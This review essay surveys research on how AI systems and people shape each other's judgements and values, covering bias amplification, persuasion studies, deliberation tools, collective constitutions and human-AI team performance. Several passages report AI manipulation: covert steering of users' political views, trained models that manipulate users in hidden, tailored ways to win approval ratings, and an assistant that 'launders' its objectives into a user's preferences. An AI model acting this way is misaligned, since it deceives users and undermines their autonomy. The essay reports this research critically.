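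The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. If the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a network that always answers "sad" is right 53% of the time, while one that answers "sad" 53% of the time is right only about 50% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, it called every set sad. A person who is still making up her mind also gives inconsistent answers, so a system that learns from her could turn a slight leaning into a firm rule and then present it to her.

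Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. The network had less influence when Glickman and Sharot told participants that it was a person, and the share of "sad" answers reached only 55%.

The same process can improve people's judgement. In another task, participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while working with a biased one made their own estimates more biased. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were less aware of the biased one's influence.

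Glickman and Sharot also asked Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the pictures showed white men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

These experiments show errors passing from people to AI and then to other people. They don't show a repeating feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. The tasks also had right answers. The researchers could tell that people had got worse because they knew how many sets were sad, but there is no such count for how much someone ought to like clips.

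### Opinions in a draft and in a conversation

Writing assistants can change opinions as well as judgements of fact. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used a GPT-3-based assistant that had hidden instructions to argue for one side and suggested how to continue whenever they paused.

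People with the pro-social-media assistant were twice as likely to argue that side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. The effect on the posts was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing, so haste explains only part of it. Few participants noticed the slant. Suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed.

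*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an assistant can change people's opinions even when they are thinking for themselves. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer might agree with five points in favour of social media and never think of the points against it. Jakesch and colleagues asked for people's opinions in the same session, so their experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

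The longest test so far found much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, some participants' chatbots began arguing against the participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

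| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, although the more sensitive attitude scale showed a slight shift. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely than others to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

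Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of the 21 points may have faded. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 of that remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also found effects lasting up to 21 days. Conversations with an AI could make people less confident in their political beliefs but not more confident.

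These results are more reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into answers about recipes than about an assistant that helps someone write a speech or plan a career, where every suggestion bears on what the person is deciding. The assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues made suggestions of this second kind, and it changed opinions within minutes. But frequent exposure may not be enough to persuade people. In the eight-week study, people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

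### The case for adapting to each other

If working with AI is going to change people anyway, it may be better to plan for that change. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 400 papers and concludes that alignment researchers mostly treat people as fixed and try to adjust only the AI. It proposes *bidirectional alignment*, in which developers fit AI to human values and people learn to understand, criticise, work with and adjust to AI.

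Much of this is uncontroversial. The students who commanded the robot scouts, for example, came to understand them better without changing their own values. Someone who learns that a chatbot invents references is better able to correct it. But the word "adapt" also covers people adjusting what they want, which makes the proposal harder to accept.

Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, turned the idea into a training method. One player must reach a goal on a grid of 8 by 8 squares but can see only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Its partner can see the whole map and sends short messages such as a direction or a number. Both players learn, and they develop a code as they go. The method limits how far each of them may drift, by adding penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

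$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\,[D(\pi^A, \pi^A_0) - \tau_A]_+ + \lambda_H\,[D(\pi^H, \pi^H_0) - \tau_H]_+ + \dots$$

$D$ measures how far a player's policy has moved from where it started, and $\tau$ is the maximum distance allowed without penalty. The brackets equal zero until the player exceeds that limit, and the $\lambda$ terms set how heavily any excess is penalized. The remaining terms keep the messages simple, bring the players' internal representations closer together and discourage a third network, an instructor, from intervening too often.

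Pairs trained this way reached the goal in 85.5% of runs, compared with 70.3% when only the AI adapted. But no people took part; the "human" in each pair was a second neural network with random errors added to its messages. The comparison condition also lacked the instructor, the learned code and the matching of representations, so the gain can't be credited to mutual adaptation alone. When Li and Song varied the method's settings, the best version succeeded in only 15.6% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 85.5% in the main result.

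Even if this result were reliable, it would be about teamwork, not values, because the goal square never moved. The limit on drift would also be hard to apply to a person. A programmer can penalise a network for changing too much, but with a human partner, the developer can only restrict what the AI does and hope that the person changes less. Li and Song acknowledge that their method raises ethical questions about AI shaping human behaviour, and that nobody has yet worked out suitable limits.

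### Adapting because there is no choice

In Overcooked, people gave way to agents that kept bumping into them. This probably made the kitchen run more smoothly, but people adapted only because the agents couldn't. If teamwork were scored by counting soups, this would look like a success.

Working with AI can also change what people want. Suppose a company replaces its help desk with a chatbot that handles only simple questions. An employee learns to phrase requests in a way it can handle, stops raising anything complicated, and after a year gives it four stars out of five. Shen and colleagues argue against aligning AI with preferences alone, partly because people's preferences adapt to their circumstances and are an unreliable guide to what they want or deserve. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work, care and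 risk, so existing preferences don't simply reflect free choice.

Employees can show that a chatbot isn't good enough by calling a colleague instead. Once they lose that option, or the skill to manage without the chatbot, their continued use of it is only weak evidence that they are content.

### Telling learning from manipulation

A good teacher also changes what people want, so banning AI from doing so would rule out much of what makes it a useful partner. Researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish acceptable influence from manipulation.

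*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by method. Rational persuasion appeals to reasons and evidence, while manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. By this standard, the open conversation about basic income was legitimate if its arguments were honest, even though it changed far more minds than the covert campaign. The slanted writing assistant is harder to classify because it offered reasons, but only for one side, and most people didn't notice the slant.

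*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists three signs that help with such cases: the influence is hidden, it exploits a weakness, and it is tailored to the individual. The paper treats whose interests the influence serves as a separate question, since hidden influence might still benefit the user. The models that Williams and colleagues trained showed all three signs, and their influence gained them thumbs-up ratings.

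*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, counts a user as having learned something if they reflect on the AI's view, work it into their own thinking and feel that the result represents their values. A change that follows naturally from correcting a factual mistake is also fine. Regret is a warning sign if it concerns values users took from the AI, but not if it only concerns an action that turned out badly.

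Tests based on the user's own verdict can fail when the AI has influenced that verdict. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that it can satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content. She would pass a test that asked whether her new view felt like her own. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls one version of this "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives gradually become the user's preferences.

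Detecting that kind of change requires evidence about what the system did, not only how the user feels. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outside auditors could send the chatbot the same prompts over time and look for a change. This should work for a campaign aimed at everyone, but it could easily miss a model that misbehaves with only 2% of its users, unless the auditors knew which kinds of user to imitate. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations of the kind the model trained on, which usually only the developer has.

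## Serving several people with different values

An AI system can manipulate the people it serves, and people who share one may also have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that can do either X or Y. It asks each of them how much each option is worth to them and picks the one with the higher total.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 6 | 4 |
| Value to Ben | 3 | 4 |
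| Total if both are honest | 9 | 8 |
| Total if Ben reports 0 and 10 | 6 | 14 |

If both are honest, the assistant picks X. If Ben says X is worth 0 to him and Y is worth 10, it picks Y, so Ben gains 1 and Ana loses 2. Ana can protect herself by exaggerating too, reporting 10 for X and 0 for Y. X and Y then both total 10, and the assistant has learned only that Ana and Ben disagree.

The person in the two-player assistance game had no reason to lie, because she and the system had the same goal. Ana and Ben have no single hidden goal for the system to learn. Even with perfect information about both people's values, the system would still need a rule for combining them. Adding up their scores selects X. Choosing the option that is best for whoever does worst selects Y, because Y gives each of them 4 and X gives Ben only 3.

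### What voting theory rules out

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this problem in a game where one robot acts for several people, its principals. Each person $h$ has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them, such as the sum. People first demonstrate what they want by doing the task themselves, and then the robot acts for everyone. Each person's payoff is

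$$U_h = \alpha\,V_h(\text{own demonstrations}) + (1-\alpha)\,V_h(\text{robot's policy})$$

where $V_h$ is how much something is worth to that person and $\alpha$ is the weight of the demonstration phase. When $\alpha$ is small, a demonstration is little more than a vote, and a theorem about voting that Gibbard proved in 1973 applies. It concerns rules under which everyone has a best strategy whatever the others do. If the robot's choice doesn't depend on chance, there are only two kinds of such rule: one person decides, or only two outcomes are possible. Allowing chance adds only lotteries over similar rules, such as picking a person at random and doing what they want.

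Ana and Ben have only two options, so neither would have a reason to lie in a simple vote. But their vote would be a tie, and a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. With three or more options, even a simple vote gives some people a reason to vote tactically, because someone whose favourite can't win does better by voting for their second choice.

Giving everyone the same number of points doesn't solve the problem. If Ana and Ben each divide one point in proportion to their values, X gets 1.03 and Y gets 0.97, but Ben can still make Y win by putting his whole point on it.

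Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people who each demonstrated one route across a grid. The robot used a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer a single reward function from both routes. The second person did best by taking the route she liked most when their wishes overlapped, but she could do better with a misleading route when they wanted different things.

### Making people do some of the work

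Lying becomes less attractive when people bear the consequences of their own demonstrations. Suppose a larger group chooses between X, Y and Z. Ben now values Z at 5, Y at 4 and X at 3, but nobody else wants Z. X and Y are tied without his vote, and ties go to X. If he votes for Y instead of Z, the robot does Y instead of X, and he gains 1 each time it acts.

Now suppose that Ben has to vote by doing the task himself ten times instead of announcing his choice. The robot counts the option he chooses most often as his vote. To vote for Y when he prefers Z, he has to do Y at least six times, which leaves him 6 worse off. Lying leaves him 5 worse off overall if the robot then acts only once, but 94 better off if it acts 100 times. The protection against lying is therefore weakest when the robot does most of the work, and people usually want a robot so that it will do most of the work.

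Fickinger and colleagues proved a general version of this for a robot that acts once, after everyone has had their turns. If people work for long enough first, frequent lying is always worse than honesty. They must work longer when a person's best options are close in value, because that person then loses less by lying. When the people and the robot act for equally long, some lies still benefit the liar. With three voters and three options, making people demonstrate their choices removes the incentive to lie in one-ninth of all possible sets of preferences.

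Even honest choices don't give the robot enough information. If Ana always does X and Ben always does Y, the robot can't tell which option has the higher total. Fickinger and colleagues designed a robot that refuses to carry out an action the same person has already chosen, so people then reveal their second and third choices. It learns the order of each person's preferences but not their strength, so it can still miss the best option. With $M$ options, the best possible total is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times the total the robot achieves.

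These results assume that people know exactly what each option is worth to them and that those values never change, which isn't true of someone who works out what she wants by reacting to drafts. They also assume that each person's values add up to the same total, which makes one person's points comparable with another's. And many shared decisions, such as a country's asylum policy, are impossible for one person to demonstrate.

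### Deliberation and the Habermas machine

A group can discuss its preferences instead of adding them up as if they were fixed. Ana and Ben might explain their reasons and come up with an option worth 5 to each of them, which beats both X and Y. In a research post, DeepMind (2020) described mathematical methods of combining preferences but considered voting and broad deliberation more promising, because they could give the principles that guide AI wider legitimacy.

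Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system to help with this. They called it the Habermas machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. It works with groups of about five people, who never talk to each other directly:

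1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions and picks a winner. Several near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this rule.
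4. The machine repeats this process to produce a few statements, and the participants rank them.
5. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The machine writes revised versions, and the group ranks those too.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups, leaving out the criticism stage. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators had training and could earn a large bonus, but they were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, though people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

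In other groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. Opinions also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share unanimously on one side rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions, but it did when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator rather than from AI in particular.

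The machine's statements reflected minority views as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticism stage. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. These results don't distinguish between people learning something and giving way. Tessler and colleagues found, however, that groups whose statements leaned towards the majority moved no further in that direction than other groups.

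They then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

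The discussions decided nothing, so participants had little reason to be tactical. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the machine assumes people are sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it with repeated use. Rankings block Ben's simplest trick, because he can put Y first but can't give it ten points. But the machine predicts his ranking from what he writes, so he could still exaggerate his opinion there.

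To include more people, the essay also suggests dividing a thousand residents into 100 groups of ten. The machine could then look for agreement between groups, and between clusters of groups, and residents could check the statement at each level. If the machine instead drew a single statement directly from all 1,000 opinions, it would be hard to tell whether it had invented some of those opinions, and the result might be too bland to be useful.

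Critics also question the lack of contact between participants. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Private mediation frees people from social pressure, but they may need to trust each other to carry out what they agreed. The trials ended with a statement, so they can't show whether that trust was missing.

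### Drafting a model's principles with the public

A group's text affects an AI system more directly if developers train a model on it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model using a list of written principles called a constitution. The model compares possible responses using instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked the public to write such a list.

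They recruited 1,002 American adults, who proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they judged irrelevant, which left 275. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and gave each statement $s$ a score:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

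This score multiplies the probability that a member of one group agrees with a statement by the corresponding probability for the other group. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77, which was enough for inclusion. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller scores 0.38 and is excluded, even though most people support it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score lets either of the two groups block a statement, but a minority too small or too scattered to form its own group cannot block one, and no group can add a principle that only its members care about.

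About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using at the time. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on serving people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

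The public's model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. People may therefore not always want an AI system to express their own opinions, and a system that copied those opinions would have missed their wish for impartiality.

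OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with this model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

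Judging actual responses avoids a weakness of voting on principles, since people can all support "be respectful" and still disagree about what counts as respectful. But participants compared the responses to each prompt in isolation and may not have weighed their wider effects on society. Someone might reasonably approve a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if the model sent a million of them.

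### Who is invited and who sets the agenda

Each of these projects left out people whom its results could affect. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because their pilot studies had produced poor data without this filter. OpenAI's participants had to read English. The British assembly discussed asylum, but only UK residents could take part. Matching a sample to a population by age and income does not ensure that it includes the people with the most at stake.

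The organisers also controlled what participants could choose from. OpenAI selected the prompts and responses. Tessler and colleagues vetted their questions to avoid offensive discussions. Anthropic's project began with 21 example statements, seven of them based on the company's own constitution. Huang and colleagues doubt that the examples affected the result much, since participants added so many other statements. Their decisions about which statements were relevant may have mattered more. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of doing so, although the statement was a clear view about what an AI should do. They also stopped at 95 ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution.

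Controlling the agenda can matter more than lying. If the organiser lists only X and Y, Ana and Ben will never get the option worth 5 to each of them, even if they are both honest.

### Whether an agreement binds the system

Even a fair process achieves little if the system doesn't follow the agreed text. The differences between Anthropic's two models suggest that the constitution had an effect, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how well such models follow individual principles. OpenAI's 80% figure doesn't measure this either, because it compares people's rankings with a model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not with how ChatGPT behaves.

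OpenAI consulted participants but didn't have to adopt their proposals. Its staff weighed participants' views against safety policy and product plans, then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't check the final wording with participants. A staff review was reasonable because participants hadn't considered risks such as mass manipulation.

Noriega and Plaza, in *Four Settings and a Proposal*, suggest how an agreement could have more force. They distinguish four settings for value alignment:

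| Setting | Example | How values take effect |
|---|---|---|
| An online system that coordinates people and AI agents | City traffic with human drivers and self-driving cars | The system enforces rules on everyone who uses it |
| One agent's behaviour | A self-driving car | Designers build values into how it makes decisions |
| A simulation for testing policies | A trial of new traffic rules | People compare the likely effects before choosing a policy |
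| Agents acting in the outside world | A financial assistant | Limits on what it may do, insurance and legal liability |

The traffic system is the clearest case of serving a group. The city, residents and car makers first agree on a list of values, such as safety and smooth traffic. They then turn each value into goals, decide how to measure those goals, and build in rules to achieve them. They check whether the system meets its goals at a reasonable cost and whether each group is satisfied by its own standards. Agreeing on measurements can expose disagreements about what a word like "safety" means. For example, residents may want fewer accidents near schools, while a car maker cares about accidents per mile.

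Once the rules are in place, they don't depend on anyone's good intentions. An automatic gate can keep cars out of a street regardless of what the driver wants or how the car's software is programmed, whereas a principle in a constitution only makes some responses more likely. But a gate can enforce only what a computer can detect, and it is much easier to detect a car entering a closed street than to detect whether a conversation is respectful. A gate also can't stop an agent that acts outside the system, which is why Noriega and Plaza turn to liability in the last setting.

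Enforcement doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, because people can still exaggerate when they choose the rules. A car maker that dislikes a strict safety rule can overstate the cost of complying. Noriega and Plaza assume that the groups can reach a consensus, and accept that the project may end if they can't. They offer no experiment on how often consensus is possible. Their design also lets the system's owner decide whether to launch it, update it or shut it down, so residents who helped write the rules would still depend on the owner to keep those rules in place.

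## Whether human-AI teams decide better than either alone

If people make the results worse in a system where they and an AI decide together, the system's owner has a reason to remove them. Suppose a hospital finds that its AI alone diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors who use the AI get 86% right. Dropping the doctors' review would save money and improve accuracy. But doctors also know things that the accuracy figures leave out, such as when a patient would rather live with some doubt than have another biopsy. Without the doctors, the hospital would lose its way of taking such wishes into account.

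In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) conclude from a mathematical model that AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

*Complementarity* means that a human-AI team does better than either member alone. Suppose a hospital's doctors get 75% right without AI and do much better with it, but the AI does better still on its own. The AI has helped the doctors, but the team falls short of complementarity. Many studies compare the team only with the unaided person, and by that measure the hospital would be a success.

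### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) draws 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted each difference into standard deviations before pooling them.

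On average, human-AI teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than the person alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The table shows how the second difference varied.

| Comparisons | Team against its better member |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation, where people produced something open-ended | +0.19 |
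| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Ratings of individual pieces also can't show the loss of variety across many writers.

Whether the person or the AI was stronger alone affected the team's performance more than the kind of task did. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. With the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help.

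Both teams could have done better than either member alone. If the person's errors and the AI's were independent, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27) and 95% of the birds, and the team would match those rates if the person always knew which one to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

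In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. The AI's explanations and statements of confidence made no significant difference. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development called this verdict overly pessimistic in an October 2026 press release, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. The release was based on a paper by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025, revised August 2026), *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They went back to the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and recorded whether each experiment had let people learn.

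In a typical study, people worked through 30 cases in a single session, without practice. They never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little way of learning where the AI was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with feedback on outcomes, though these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
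| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never learn the right answer have no way to guard against this. Feedback lets them learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany mistakes, which would explain why the gap is widest in the bottom row. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

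The figures justify running better experiments more than they support conclusions about teams. The +0.30 estimate is based on 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues state that their results are correlational.

How well a team decides also depends on what its human members learn. In three studies with data on every case, participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals. Someone who learns only to follow the AI can match its accuracy but not exceed it. Exceeding it requires learning when the AI is wrong, and people in many jobs don't get the feedback they would need to learn that. A doctor, for example, may not find out for years whether a diagnosis was right.

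### When a second opinion repeats the first

Even a well-informed person can add nothing if she makes the same mistakes as the AI. Say an estate agent and an AI each estimate what a house will sell for, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. Measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the agent's 1.5. They average their estimates. The variance of the result is

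$$\mathrm{Var} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_H^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_H\right)$$

where $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_H$ are the two standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, the variance is (1 + 2.25) / 4 = 0.81, which is better than the AI's 1. But the agent and the AI may both start from the same recent sales, and go wrong together when those sales were unusual. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is (1 + 2.25 + 2.4) / 4 = 1.41, worse than the AI's. In both cases the average is better than the agent's own 2.25, so a study that left out the AI alone would miss the difference.

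They could also give the agent's estimate less than half the weight.

| Correlation between errors | Variance, equal shares | Best share for the agent | Variance with that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 14% | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0% | 1.00 |

Weighting the agent's and the AI's estimates equally no longer improves on the AI's own estimate once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.25. Above a correlation of two-thirds, giving the agent's estimate any weight makes the combined estimate worse than the AI's own.

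People rarely do this calculation, and they often don't know how much of the AI's evidence they already have. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when a person mistakes repeated evidence for a second opinion, a habit known as correlation neglect.

Suppose a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A scan raises the odds to four to one in favour, and the doctor's examination then cuts them by a factor of six. The odds are now 4 to 6, a probability of 40%. The AI has only the scan, so it reports 80%. If the doctor counts that as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by four a second time and gets 16 to 6, or 73%. Neither she nor the AI has misread anything, but she treats a patient who probably isn't ill.

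The model describes the AI by its capability (how informative its evidence is) and the overlap (the share of that evidence the person already has). A person who allows for the overlap and weighs the AI correctly never does worse with it than without it. If she ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully, the results depend on the size of the overlap. At 90% overlap, the AI lowers her accuracy if its capability is below 80% of hers and does better alone if its capability is above about 107% of hers, so the team is the best option only between those levels. At 50% overlap, the AI never makes her worse, and the team stays ahead until the AI's capability reaches 162% of hers.

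Distrusting the AI can protect such a person. If the doctor gave the AI's report a little over a quarter of its proper weight, she would put the odds at just under even and might order another test. But the same distrust would lead her to underuse good advice when the AI has information she lacks.

Kong and colleagues found this waste when they applied the model to real people. They used ChatBench, a data set in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning before and after seeing an AI's response. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. But people working with GPT-4o got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the team and the AI alone both got about 79%.

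The participants gave the AI a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap was small, an estimated 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out people ignoring it completely. The experiment therefore supports the part of the theory about trust. The harm from double-counting remains a prediction for jobs where people and AI share much more evidence, as a radiologist and an AI reading the same scan might.

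When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they switched to its answer 70% of the time. A simple rule based on their confidence and the AI's record would have switched 92% of the time and raised the team's score to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than people did, probably because people could read Llama's reasoning and see when it was poor.

One remedy is to train AI on what its users tend to miss, even if that doesn't make the AI more accurate on its own. Another is to change what the person sees. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a radiologist who makes a wrong diagnosis and takes the AI's agreement as proof that it is right. The interface could show how uncertain the AI is and suggest another source.

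A third option is to collect human and AI judgements separately and combine them by formula. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems did better than groups of either kind alone. People and AI made different mistakes, which cancelled out. Berger and colleagues note that complementarity is well documented for statistical combinations of independent judgements, but hard to get when a person has to weigh the AI's advice herself. Pooling keeps human judgement in the result, but no single person can stop a decision she objects to.

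### Software developers at work

Most of these experiments used short tasks and people with nothing at stake. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

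The true saving was probably larger, because the people who gained most from AI avoided the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one described avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then.

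Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than measuring it, but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, though METR is sceptical of this figure. People also take on different work once they have AI, so how much faster they do their old tasks is not a measure of how much more value they produce.

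In METR's latest follow-up, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success.

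A stronger model may make less difference in ordinary work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses a US export control directive that left customers without Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, when the best model they could still use scored 10.8 points lower on a coding benchmark. The study tracks how often projects accepted these developers' code changes before, during and after the gap, and compares them with developers who had never used Fable 5. It concludes that the higher-scoring models did not get more work done. Acceptance is a rough measure, since developers who lose their best tool may attempt easier changes. But the result would also make sense if the slow part of the job is deciding what to build and checking it, which a better model doesn't remove.

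The gains could add up differently across a whole company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

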